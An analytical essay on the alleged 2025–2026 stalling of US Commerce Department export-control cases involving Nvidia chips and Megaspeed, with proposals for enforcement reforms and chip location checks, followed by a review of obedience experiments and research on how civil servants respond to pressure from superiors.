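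BIS finally filed the listing on 23 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that it covered Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia, with a presumption that BIS would deny any licence application. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the evidence BIS held in late 2025, the bureau could probably have met that standard a year earlier. The most visible change during that year was that Megaspeed became a national scandal.

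Whoever drafts a listing also partly controls how strong it is. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left Footnote 4 out of Megaspeed's listing. That designation extends a listing to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Nvidia's processors mostly come from a factory in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of them. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. Pereira's *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS also rejects McGuire's reading. McGuire probably overstated the problem for the most advanced chips, but the omission may matter for weaker ones.

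Commerce may have had a legitimate reason to wait. Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick might have held off to avoid angering China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Foreign policy is one of the things the committee is supposed to consider, so Commerce could have made that argument to the other members and voted no. They could then have outvoted it or appealed, but because Commerce delayed without a vote, they had no decision to appeal.

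### The claims that dozens of cases stalled

Megaspeed may not have been the only case. On 3 December 2026 CBS News reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025. It relied on four people familiar with Commerce's enforcement arm, all anonymous because they feared retaliation. One of them said "50 or 60 investigations" were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One said Teter and Kessler spoke several times a day. A Commerce official said cases on some high-volume exporters "just went away".

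Four former officials had already described something similar in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, published in November. One said that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had arrived, and that the department's directors did nothing about it. All of these sources are anonymous, so the two reports may share some of them.

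The December sources said frustrated investigators began taking their leads to the FBI. "You don't normally bring a partner in unless you are really stopped up," a former law enforcement official told CBS. The sources' main example is Super Micro, a Californian server maker. BIS began the investigation, and the Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. He denies the charge.

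That may be true of Super Micro, but a referral alone is weak evidence of obstruction. BIS and the Justice Department routinely share cases that turn criminal. Kurland (2024), then a senior BIS enforcement official, described such coordination to senators well before the present dispute. A file showing that officers recommended action and a superior then neither approved nor rejected it would be much stronger evidence.

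Lutnick's spokesman denies that Lutnick interfered in any case. On 5 December Lutnick dismissed the reports as "made up crap", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang testimony row*. BIS told Bloomberg that its enforcement was "at an all-time high". Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the stalled cases. Huang told House lawmakers that he knew of no export violations. Under further questioning he acknowledged that there was evidence of chip smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

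The Commerce and Justice Departments also point to prosecutions, counting seventeen defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These charges are real enforcement, but they are consistent with what the anonymous officials said. If officers were taking their best leads to the FBI, criminal charges could rise while BIS's own cases stalled.

The claim that Kessler kept unusually tight control over Nvidia matters is fairly well supported, because Bloomberg and CBS both heard it from people inside or close to the bureau. The figure of 50 or 60 cases comes from only one person. Some of those cases may have stalled because the evidence was thin or experienced investigators had left. The inspector general's auditors, after all, found checks that had been open for more than a year with no sign of pressure on anyone.

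Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has told the Commerce Department to keep all its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and has asked Kessler to testify on 10 December, according to Business Today's *Howard Lutnick refuses to testify before Congress on Nvidia chip scandal*. On 3 December the committee authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*. International Business Times' *The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get round the controls, and that the department denies it.

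By 5 December these inquiries had produced testimony but no findings. The House chairmen released the transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December, but it is of limited help. He remembered discussing Megaspeed with Teter but not the details, and said he routinely deletes his messages. Commerce's inspector general has also begun evaluating how BIS oversees advanced chips. The inquiries will probably continue after control of Congress changes in January. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to succeed Mast, has promised public hearings with administration witnesses, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*.

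### What staff could do about each kind of pressure

None of the published accounts describes a superior telling an officer to falsify a result or let a smuggler go. If the accounts are accurate, the pressure came through ordinary management decisions, most of which could have an innocent explanation.

A former employee told CBS that Kessler "made everything go through him." When every decision needs one person's approval, a case can lapse without anyone rejecting it, possibly just because that person is busy. The same employee said Kessler would ask for a memo with options he could take to "a decision maker".

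Staff can put a recommendation at the top of such a memo, along with the date after which delay will do harm, for instance because the chips are about to move. They can note in the case file that the request is waiting and who has it. They can also do the work that needs no approval. Bloomberg's reporters found the 50,000 missing chips in trade records, and a BIS analyst could have done the same without contacting Nvidia.

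An investigator who needs permission to contact Nvidia can't easily follow up a doubtful inventory. Staff under an order such as the ban on naming Megaspeed can ask for its scope in writing and request exceptions for particular letters, naming the recipient and the question. A superior may find a general confidentiality rule easier to defend than a refusal to let an officer ask a warehouse how many servers it holds. Staff should also establish early whether "external" includes other government departments. If it does, they may need a further exception to share evidence with the Justice Department.

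Kessler, the officers' superior, also dealt with Nvidia's lawyer, Teter, on matters besides Megaspeed. In early 2026 Kessler sent Teter the draft security conditions for selling H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several US agencies. It is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

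Regulators have to consult exporters about whether a rule will work. But Kessler was relying on Nvidia's help with policy while his bureau was investigating one of Nvidia's large customers, and staff could not know what else came up in his conversations with the company. Besides getting Kessler's answer in writing, they could have asked him to add a note of his calls with Teter to the case file, although he would have been free to refuse.

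Officers who want a company on the Entity List can't make their superiors circulate the proposal, but State, Defense and Energy can each submit one too. Officers can share their evidence with colleagues in those departments through the usual channels, and a proposal from another department is harder to set aside than an internal memo. Commerce would still chair the review, so the other department should ask for the date of circulation in writing. Officers lose this option if they are also forbidden to discuss the company outside BIS, so restrictions on communication can do more damage than they first seem to.

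In November 2026 The Atlantic reported that Commerce had moved BIS agents to Lutnick's personal security detail after some of his regular guards quit. Five people familiar with the matter said the agents travelled on his private jet and guarded his homes, according to RedState. Two former officials said three or four of the bureau's fewer than 200 agents usually served on the detail at a time. Commerce confirmed that it had "temporarily detailed" some agents and said the secretary faced the most serious threats in the department's history, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Goon’s Shocking Secret Bodyguard Move Exposed*.

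Nobody has shown that the agents' absence delayed a particular case or that Commerce chose agents because of what they were investigating. But field agents carry more than twenty cases each on average, so the absence of three or four could leave 60 to 80 cases without their usual investigator. An agent who has to go can write a handover note listing every open case, its next step and the date that step is due, and ask the supervisor to name a replacement for each case. If the supervisor names nobody for a sensitive case, the note will at least record the gap.

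### Recorded reasons, deadlines and a second agency

All of these responses require a fairly junior person to create a record that a superior may not want. Making the record compulsory would be safer, because then keeping it wouldn't look like defiance.

BIS could require a signed reason whenever someone closes an investigation, with the name of the person who decided and a list of any contacts with the companies involved. Because BIS never closed the Megaspeed case, the rule would also have to cover cases left open, perhaps by requiring a similar entry after 90 days without action. The entries could be confidential but open to the inspector general. A determined superior could still write "insufficient evidence" every time, but would be signing a statement that the officers' own reports might contradict.

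Deadlines would help more with the Entity List. Senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill to force a blacklisting decision within 30 days, according to Pereira. The regulations already allow only 30 days for a vote, so a new deadline would change little unless it started when an agency submitted its proposal, before the chair could hold it back. BIS would need a second deadline for publishing the result.

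Congress would also have to decide what happens when Commerce misses a deadline. Listing the company automatically would be drastic, because a firm could lose its suppliers without anyone judging the evidence. A better default would be to send the proposal to the next committee up and notify Congress. Commerce might respond by voting no on anything it had not had time to study, but the other members could outvote it, and its vote would be on record. This would probably have made more difference in the Megaspeed case than any other remedy, since by Bessent's account several agencies already agreed.

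A second agency that can act independently gives officers somewhere to take a blocked case. If the CBS sources are right, this worked in the Super Micro case. But prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, so they will pass over many cases that BIS could settle with a fine or a listing. A second agency can also stop the first from acting, as the Justice Department's request did in the Megaspeed case. Such requests should be in writing, lapse after a fixed period unless Justice renews them, and leave the Entity List committee free to vote.

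The White House can also assign the drafting to another agency, as it did in November 2026 when the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on overseas data centres. This bypasses a reluctant department, but all these agencies answer to the president, so a second agency would offer little protection if the pressure came from the White House itself.

### Checking where chips are without sending an officer

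End-use checks are open to pressure partly because there are few of them, and a superior can influence which sites officers visit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News. The wide range suggests that occasional visits reveal little about smuggling.

Reason (2025), citing Reuters, reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in selected chip shipments that were already under investigation. Someone still has to choose which shipments to track, and a smuggler who finds a tracker can leave it in a warehouse.

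Another approach is to check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server. The chip holds a secret digital key. A trusted server nearby sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 100 × *t* kilometres from the server.

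If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a Megaspeed chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. Guangzhou, in southern China, is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even at the full speed of light, a signal could travel only 1,500 kilometres each way in 10 milliseconds, which is not far enough to reach China's nearest province.

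A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't speed it up, so a fast response is good evidence that the chip is outside China, unless someone manages to copy the key out of the chip. A slow response is much weaker evidence because the network may be congested, and a chip that doesn't respond may just be switched off. Officers would still have to investigate those cases, but they could choose from a list of doubtful chips instead of guessing among thousands of shipments.

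Such a check would also work on chips whose labels smugglers had removed, because the key is inside the chip. A smuggling ring investigated in Operation Gatekeeper, an American case, bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers and stripped off the manufacturer's labels, according to a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton.

A location check would have helped only partly with Megaspeed. The server can check only the chips on its register, which would have to be built from the factory's serial numbers because the sales lists that Nvidia gave BIS were 50,000 chips short. A location check also would not reveal who was using the chips, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia while the hardware stays where the licence requires.

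Superiors could ignore the results as easily as they can ignore an officer's memo. If the alerts went only to the head of BIS, one official could still hold them back, as in the old system. The alerts should go to BIS investigators, the Justice Department and the other members of the Entity List committee at the same time.

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga are the lead sponsors of the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification. After the Super Micro indictments, they asked Lutnick to start on some of its anti-diversion provisions without waiting for Congress, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026). BISI, a British research institute, forecasts in *AI Chip Smuggling* that chip companies will resist because of the cost and complexity. The chairmen of three House committees want the act in the annual defence bill, according to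 The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). On 4 December, two of them were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year.

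## Estimating how staff respond to pressure

Under pressure, some of the officers investigating Nvidia's customers forwarded an awkward email to their superior, some took leads to the FBI, and some apparently let cases lapse. People who design or evaluate such an office would like to know in advance how many of its staff are likely to respond in each way. Nobody seems to have measured this among export officers, access staff or safety auditors, so an estimate has to draw on obedience experiments, theories about how officials behave, and surveys and personnel records of other civil servants.

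### Obedience in the laboratory

Between August 1961 and May 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments on obedience, mostly at Yale University. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. Each volunteer acted as a "teacher", reading word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and giving him an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor who cried out and later fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 teachers went to the maximum of 450 volts.

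The baseline figure is not typical of the 23 versions Milgram ran. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used his data sheets to compare the 21 versions in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock, and found that 43.6 percent of the 740 participants did so. The versions below are the most relevant to an office. Milgram tested few people in each, so the last column gives the range in which the true share probably lies.

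| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 63% | 46–77% |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number and goes | 9 of 40 | 23% | 11–38% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions and goes | 15 of 40 | 38% | 23–54% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% | 3–24% |
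| Two fellow teachers urge the volunteer on | 29 of 40 | 73% | 56–85% |
| Volunteer reads the words, someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 93% | 80–98% |
| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 3% | 0–13% |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room, so staff will probably be less obedient to a superior who telephones than to one standing at their desk. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) also reports that several participants evaded an order they disliked while the experimenter was away, giving weaker shocks than they were supposed to without telling him.

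The version with two experimenters resembles the position of control staff, whose superiors may give orders that conflict with the regulations. But the second experimenter was in the room, telling the teacher to stop. Written regulations have less force, and an officer would probably need a deputy or a lawyer to speak up for them.

The most worrying result for an enforcement office is that nearly all the volunteers who only read out the words carried on when someone else pressed the switch. Much of the work of control staff is at least as indirect. For example, a specialist who leaves a company off the list of visits does not ship any chips, and may never learn whether anyone else did.

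Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006 with 70 adults. To protect them, he stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, found that 70 percent of his main group were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 percent of Milgram's teachers. Of Milgram's teachers who passed 150 volts, 79 percent continued to the highest voltage. If the same share of those ready to go on in Burger's group had done so, about 55 percent of the group would have reached the highest voltage, not far below Milgram's figure.

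Burger also had 30 participants watch another teacher refuse, and 63 percent of them were still ready to continue, hardly fewer than the 70 percent among those who saw no refusal. Milgram's volunteers saw two people refuse, one after the other, and later in the session, so both results may be right. But a manager shouldn't count on one colleague's refusal to change what the rest of the team does.

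### Why people obeyed

Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's teachers kept giving shocks. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (a different Haslam from the one who reanalysed the data sheets) argue that teachers continued if they identified with the science and with the experimenter as its representative, and stopped if they identified with the learner. On this account, those who continued were not obeying blindly.

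In an early test, observers read Milgram's descriptions of the different versions of his experiment and estimated how much each would lead them to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Milgram's participants had obeyed more in the versions with high estimates for the experimenter, and less in those with high estimates for the learner. *Shock Treatment* concedes that such estimates, made long after the experiments, are weak evidence, because Milgram never measured identification himself.

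Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues told participants in an online version that they were advancing either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to follow instructions further for neuroscience, the more typical science. Participants did so in the first two studies but not in the third.

If Haslam and Reicher are even partly right, the reason a superior gives matters a good deal. An officer who joined BIS to keep advanced chips out of China will probably resist a request to drop a case as a favour to a company, but may willingly go along if the superior explains that the sale keeps Chinese firms dependent on American technology. The second kind of pressure is harder to notice because nobody feels pushed.

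Identifying with colleagues can also help people resist. In the BBC Prison Study, Reicher and Haslam randomly made some men guards and others prisoners. According to *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, the prisoners came to see themselves as a group and successfully challenged the guards. Later, another close-knit group plotted to set up a much harsher regime. A close-knit team will be hard to pressure, but its members may also drop a case together.

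Other explanations rely less on belief. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) mentions a social norm against openly defying people in authority, and a tendency to continue whatever one has started. Milgram's teachers began with a trivial shock. Similarly, a superior who asks staff to delay a visit by a week, and later by another week, may get more compliance than one who asks them to drop the whole case.

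### What a laboratory hour leaves out

Milgram's figures are too unreliable to apply directly to these staff. Haslam and colleagues note that the experimenter often went beyond his script and that many participants doubted the set-up. The volunteers also spent only about an hour with a stranger and could not ask anyone else for advice. An officer can think about an order overnight, read the guidance and phone a lawyer, which should make obedience less likely than in the laboratory.

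Other differences suggest the opposite, that staff may obey more often than the volunteers did. The volunteers had no job to lose and would never see the experimenter again. A volunteer also had to press another switch to obey, and could end the harm by doing nothing. An export officer usually obeys by leaving the file alone, and has to write a memo or book a flight to resist. Volunteers who could choose their own voltage almost never went to the maximum, but officers left to themselves may just as naturally leave a doubtful file alone.

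It is therefore safer to take from the experiments which conditions raise or lower obedience, and to look elsewhere for how many people obey.

### Three theories about officials who disagree

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who dislike what their organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or try to change things from inside, which he called voice. Kucinskas and Zylan explain in *Civil servant exodus* that, for Hirschman, a loyal worker puts off leaving and pushes for improvement first. This suggests that officers who are attached to the bureau will argue before they resign, while those with good offers elsewhere may leave without arguing. Hirschman also worried that the people who care most about quality would be among the first to go, leaving nobody to complain.

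In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates focused more on officials who stay in their jobs. They distinguished those who do the work, those who don't do it because they oppose the policy ("dissent shirking"), and those who actively undermine the policy. They found that American officials mostly work, and that their own and their colleagues' preferences affect this more than a supervisor's rewards and punishments do. If they are right, a superior can't easily stop staff from pursuing cases they believe in or make them pursue dull ones.

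Rosemary O'Leary studied officials who stay in their jobs and secretly resist, a practice she called "guerrilla government". She collected 30 methods that dissatisfied officials had used, including stalling, leaking, obeying a superior in public while disobeying in private, and letting a superior's mistakes go uncorrected. In her account, officials turn to these methods when open objection is useless or too risky, and above all when an order offends their sense of right and wrong.

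These theories predict different responses from an officer who thinks an order is wrong and sees no hope of changing it. Hirschman would expect the officer to resign, and O'Leary would expect the officer to stay and work against the order in private. Brehm and Gates would expect the officer to carry on with the case as long as colleagues approved. Loyalty also may not keep people in their jobs. Kucinskas and Zylan describe research by the sociologist Elizabeth Hoffman on a cooperative food distributor whose workers were strongly attached to it. These workers were more likely than those at a conventional company to mention leaving over a grievance, apparently because they felt more betrayed.

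All three theories need adapting before they fit control staff under pressure. Most of the examples behind them concern officials whose superiors want something done, so a resentful official can resist by doing less. But when a superior wants a smuggling case left alone, doing less helps the superior. An officer may leave the case alone out of fear, laziness or agreement with the superior, and the result is the same. Brehm and Gates's shirkers would therefore help the superior whatever their opinions. This alone is reason to expect less resistance in an enforcement office than studies of other officials suggest.

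### What officials say they would do

The most detailed figures come from *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed Brazilian federal officials in the capital between July and September 2017. The president, Michel Temer, had come to power through a disputed impeachment and recently been caught on tape apparently discussing bribes. The researchers invited 26,616 officials in 14 institutions, and 3,999 replied. About 1,700 answered all the questions on how they would resist and how strongly they felt about public service.

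They asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy which they were convinced would seriously harm society. The percentages below said they would respond in the given way often or almost always:

- 64 percent would try to persuade management to stop.
- 38 percent would privately urge colleagues not to carry out the policy.
- 34 percent would quit.
- 30 percent would privately inform outside groups or the media.
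- 25 percent would privately disobey.
- 24 percent would privately undermine the policy inside the agency.

Only 7.5 percent would rarely or never do any of these. Most people who were willing to sabotage the policy were also willing to object to it, so quiet and open resistance seem to go together more than O'Leary's theory suggests. Officials with a strong commitment to public service were more willing to object and to quit, and slightly more willing to sabotage. Managers were more willing than other staff to object and less willing to sabotage.

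Officials who thought they could easily be dismissed, or whose work was closely supervised, were less willing to sabotage, but no less willing to object or leave. Brehm and Gates would have expected supervision to matter less. If this result holds elsewhere, it suggests that an office can supervise its staff without silencing them, which is encouraging for those who design such offices. But Brazilian career officials have strong protection against dismissal, so probably few of those who thought they could easily be dismissed were at as much risk of it as an employee of an American AI company.

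People may also hesitate to admit to disobedience, so Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) used list experiments to survey 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys under a far-right president. In a list experiment, half the participants see a list of harmless statements and report how many apply to them, without saying which. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.4, the sensitive statement would apply to about 40 percent of people, though no individual would have admitted it. Many of the attorneys were willing to shirk when given an antidemocratic order, but fewer were willing to sabotage it. Resistance was stronger among attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous.

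Mariana Costa Silveira and five colleagues tested which features of an agency make officials more willing to resist. They invited 296,048 Brazilian officials in 2023, the year after Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency, and 2,481 completed the survey, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Each official judged six imaginary situations in which the researchers randomly varied support from colleagues, ties to professional associations, the agency's expertise and its channels for raising concerns. Guedes-Neto, one of the researchers, says that supportive colleagues, professional associations and credible channels all made officials more willing to resist openly. Officials were less willing to resist silently when colleagues disagreed.

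Fewer than 1% of the people invited finished that survey, and those who did may well have been unusually keen on resistance, so it is risky to use the results to estimate what share of Brazilian officials would resist. The low response affects the comparison between agencies less, because the situations each person saw were assigned at random. Interviews gave similar results. Kucinskas and Silveira, in *Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure*, interviewed 82 Brazilian and 79 American civil servants and found that supportive professional cultures helped people take principled action at personal risk.

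### What officials have done

Staff under Bolsonaro resisted pressure less well than these answers would suggest. Bersch and Lotta's *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance* draws on more than 100 interviews with officials, with environmental agencies as its main case. Staff had passed competitive exams and had secure jobs, and at first they resisted. But the government learned from its failures, changed its methods and eventually dominated many key parts of the bureaucracy.

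Dias and Schapiro (2026), in *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state*, give a more hopeful account of the same field. They found that resistance worked where several institutions had overlapping authority, so that the president did not control them all, and where agencies kept their autonomy and their capacity to act. The two accounts can be reconciled, because individual officials were willing to resist in both but seem to have lost in the end when no authority was outside the president's reach. An estimate of how staff respond in the first month of pressure should therefore not be used to predict how they will respond in the third year.

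In the United States, career government staff mostly do not leave in protest when the president changes. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees came and went with their party, but career staff did not, and at any time a sizable share of them worked for leaders whose politics differed from their own. They may have worked less well under those leaders. When a procurement officer and the president were on different political sides, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were on average 8 percent higher than the mean overrun. Spenkuch and colleagues think the officers were less motivated. Departures among the most senior career executives do rise somewhat in a new president's first year.

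Kucinskas and Zylan interviewed dozens of federal civil servants during Trump's first term. About 80 percent felt that their own values, their professional standards and their leaders' expectations were in conflict, and more than a quarter eventually left the government. Some certainly left because of the conflict, but the departure figure alone doesn't show that many did, because nearly 30 percent of any group would leave over four years at the ordinary federal rate of eight or nine departures per hundred staff each year.

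The second Trump administration put much heavier pressure on federal staff as a whole. *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* (DeSilver, 2026) reports that 348,219 people left federal jobs in 2025, 81 percent more than the year before and about 15 percent of the workforce. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, shrank by 13.8 percent.

It is hard to say how many of them chose to leave. In December 2025 the government's personnel office expected about 317,000 departures for the year and classed only 24,000 of them as involuntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce's Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). The office attributed another 129,000 to routine attrition. But an employee who accepted an offer to resign because a layoff looked likely would count as voluntary, and Kucinskas and Zylan put the number who took the government's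 main offer at 154,000. None of these figures separate employees who left in protest from those who left because it was a sensible response to a bad situation.

*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) comes closer to separating how staff feel from what they do. It uses a quarterly Gallup panel of about 20,000 American workers to compare federal employees with similar state and local government employees, whose conditions had not changed. Federal employees' job satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations in the second quarter of 2025 and was still well down in early 2026. The share looking for another job rose by about eight percentage points early in 2025, but the difference disappeared later that year.

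Democrats and independents became much unhappier than Republicans, yet Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in who left. Morale stayed low among those who remained. In a survey of more than 10,000 federal workers, 7 percent thought their political leaders inspired high motivation, according to Washington Technology's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores 'layer cake of trauma'* (2026).

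Taken together, the records suggest that most unhappy officials stay, and that some of them work with less enthusiasm.

### A profile of an imaginary team

Suppose an export enforcement team has 20 career staff with ordinary civil-service protection. Each in turn handles the case of the same data-centre company, and a senior official phones to say the bureau would rather leave the company alone. The official puts nothing in writing, and no rule has changed.

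The table below compares what the Brazilian survey would imply for 20 people with a more cautious estimate. The first four rows describe the first month and add up to 20. People who leave during the year are already counted in those rows.

| Response | Implied by the survey | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object openly and keep the case going meanwhile | 13 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Say nothing and keep working on the case | 5 | 2 | 1–5 |
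| Stall, leaving the case open with no next step | – | 8 | 4–12 |
| Drop the case without a note | – | 5 | 2–10 |
| Leave within a year | 7 | 3 | 1–5 |

The estimate for open objection is well under half the survey figure. The Brazilian officials imagined a policy they were certain was harmful, while an officer who gets a vague phone call may think there is a good reason for the call. People also tend to overestimate defiance. Psychiatrists who read a description of Milgram's baseline experiment expected about one person in 800 to give the maximum shock, and five in eight did. Cutting 13 to five is a judgment, and someone who thought well of the team could defend eight.

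A quarter of the Brazilian officials said they would privately disobey. For this team, disobeying privately means pursuing a case that the superior wants left alone. That takes effort and leaves traces in the system, so the estimate is two people instead of five.

No study shows how many of the other 13 would stall and how many would drop the case. Stalling gets the larger share because it lets an officer avoid a quarrel and a clear breach of the rules, and because the Brazilian attorneys preferred shirking to anything more active. This split is little better than a guess, but it affects the outcome less than the other figures do because the company goes unchecked either way, although a stalled case is easier to revive.

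The estimate for leaving is better supported. Of 20 people, about two would leave in an ordinary year at the 2024 federal rate, and three would leave at the 2025 rate. Seven of the 20 might say they would quit.

So perhaps seven of the 20 would still be applying the rule after a month. That number would fall if the official called again and insisted, since people who object at first can later give way. The estimate also treats the 20 as deciding separately, which colleagues rarely do.

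Someone assessing a real office should move these figures to fit it:

- If the official comes in person and gives a direct order, move two or three people from objecting or stalling to dropping the case.
- If the team's own supervisor disagrees with the official and tells staff so, move about four people into open objection. Milgram's two experimenters and the Brazilian findings on colleagues both support a shift in this direction.
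- If staff believe the official's reason, expect less objection and less stalling, because they will think that dropping the case is right.
- If staff only handle one step of the case, such as choosing which sites to visit, expect more of them to go along.
- If staff have weak job protection, as access employees at an AI company do, expect less quiet resistance. Skilled people with good offers elsewhere may also leave sooner than civil servants would.

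The sizes of these shifts are rough, and adding several of them together mechanically would be a mistake. Their main use is to make an assessor state which features of the office the forecast depends on.

### How departures change the team

Schuster and colleagues warn that resistance may fade over time, because the officials most willing to object are also the most willing to leave. In their survey, 79 percent of would-be leavers would object to a harmful policy, compared with 56 percent of the rest. The gap was proportionally wider for sabotage, at 11 percent against 3 percent. The sabotage figures must use a stricter count than the figures for single acts.

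The effect on open objection is smaller than the warning suggests. If every would-be leaver in the survey had resigned, the share willing to object would have fallen from 64 percent to 56 percent. In the imaginary team, objectors would be about 1.4 times as common among the three people who leave as among the 17 who stay. One of the three and four of the 17 would be objectors, so the departures would lower the share of objectors in the team from 25 percent to 24 percent.

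The result is quite different if the pressure itself drives objectors out. Suppose that 30 percent of them leave each year, perhaps because their superior keeps reassigning them, while only 10 percent of the others do. The team still loses 15 percent of its staff in the first year, the same share as the federal government lost in 2025. But after three years, fewer than two of the five objectors remain. If the superior has filled every vacancy with someone who will not object, fewer than one in ten of the team would speak up.

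For broad cuts such as those of 2025, the milder case seems more likely, because Fenizia and Makridis found no partisan difference in who left. But party is an imperfect guide to who objects, and a government-wide average could easily hide one office where a superior has singled people out. Newcomers also made up a disproportionate share of the 2025 departures. DeSilver found that staff with less than two years' experience, most of whom lacked full protection against dismissal, fell from 16.2 to 10.3 percent of the federal workforce. The people who remained were on average safer in their jobs, which may have made quiet resistance a little easier.

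An office's turnover rate is the same in both cases, since each begins with three departures from a team of 20. A manager or inspector can learn more by listing the people who left and checking how many had objected to an order in the year before they went.

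## What happens when outside support is withdrawn

The estimate for the imaginary team assumed that each of its 20 members decided alone. In practice, an officer's choice depends partly on what the officer expects colleagues to do. The specialist who proposes an unfavourable rating for the company with the missing chips needs a supervisor to accept it, an investigator to take up the lead and a lawyer to defend any penalty. If the specialist expects them all to let the case drop, proposing the rating will seem pointless and may annoy a superior. The others are in much the same position, so all four may want to apply the rule and still not do it.

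Outside support affects what staff expect of one another. While Congress asks for yearly figures on end-use checks, each export control officer knows that the others also have a reason to do them. If Congress stops asking, all the officers can lose that assurance at once, and enforcement can collapse even though none of them has changed their mind about restricting chip exports to China.

### Who guards the guardians

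The Roman poet Juvenal joked that it was useless to put a wife under guard, because the guards could not be trusted either. If every guard needs another guard, the chain of guards never ends. In his Nobel Prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked whether the problem was as hopeless as Juvenal thought.

Hurwicz distinguished the game that lawmakers want people to play from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. A rule is well enforced if people do better by making legal moves than illegal ones. But he noted that a person who normally obeys the law may gain nothing from obeying it when everyone else is breaking it.

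Hurwicz described several ways to end the chain of guards. Voters can remove the supervisors of corrupt officials. Ambitious officials can make their careers by catching corrupt ones, as happened at an agency where staff had been sharing their bribes with their superiors. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the guard of the treasure watching the last guard in the chain. Some people enforce rules because they believe in them, and have enough power or standing to influence others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they might be rare.

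Oversight of export enforcement works something like a circle. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supervises the officers, Congress and the inspector general watch the head of BIS, and officers can tell Congress or the inspector general what they have seen. The circle breaks if any part fails. For example, an officer's report is of little use if the congressional committee that receives it has lost interest.

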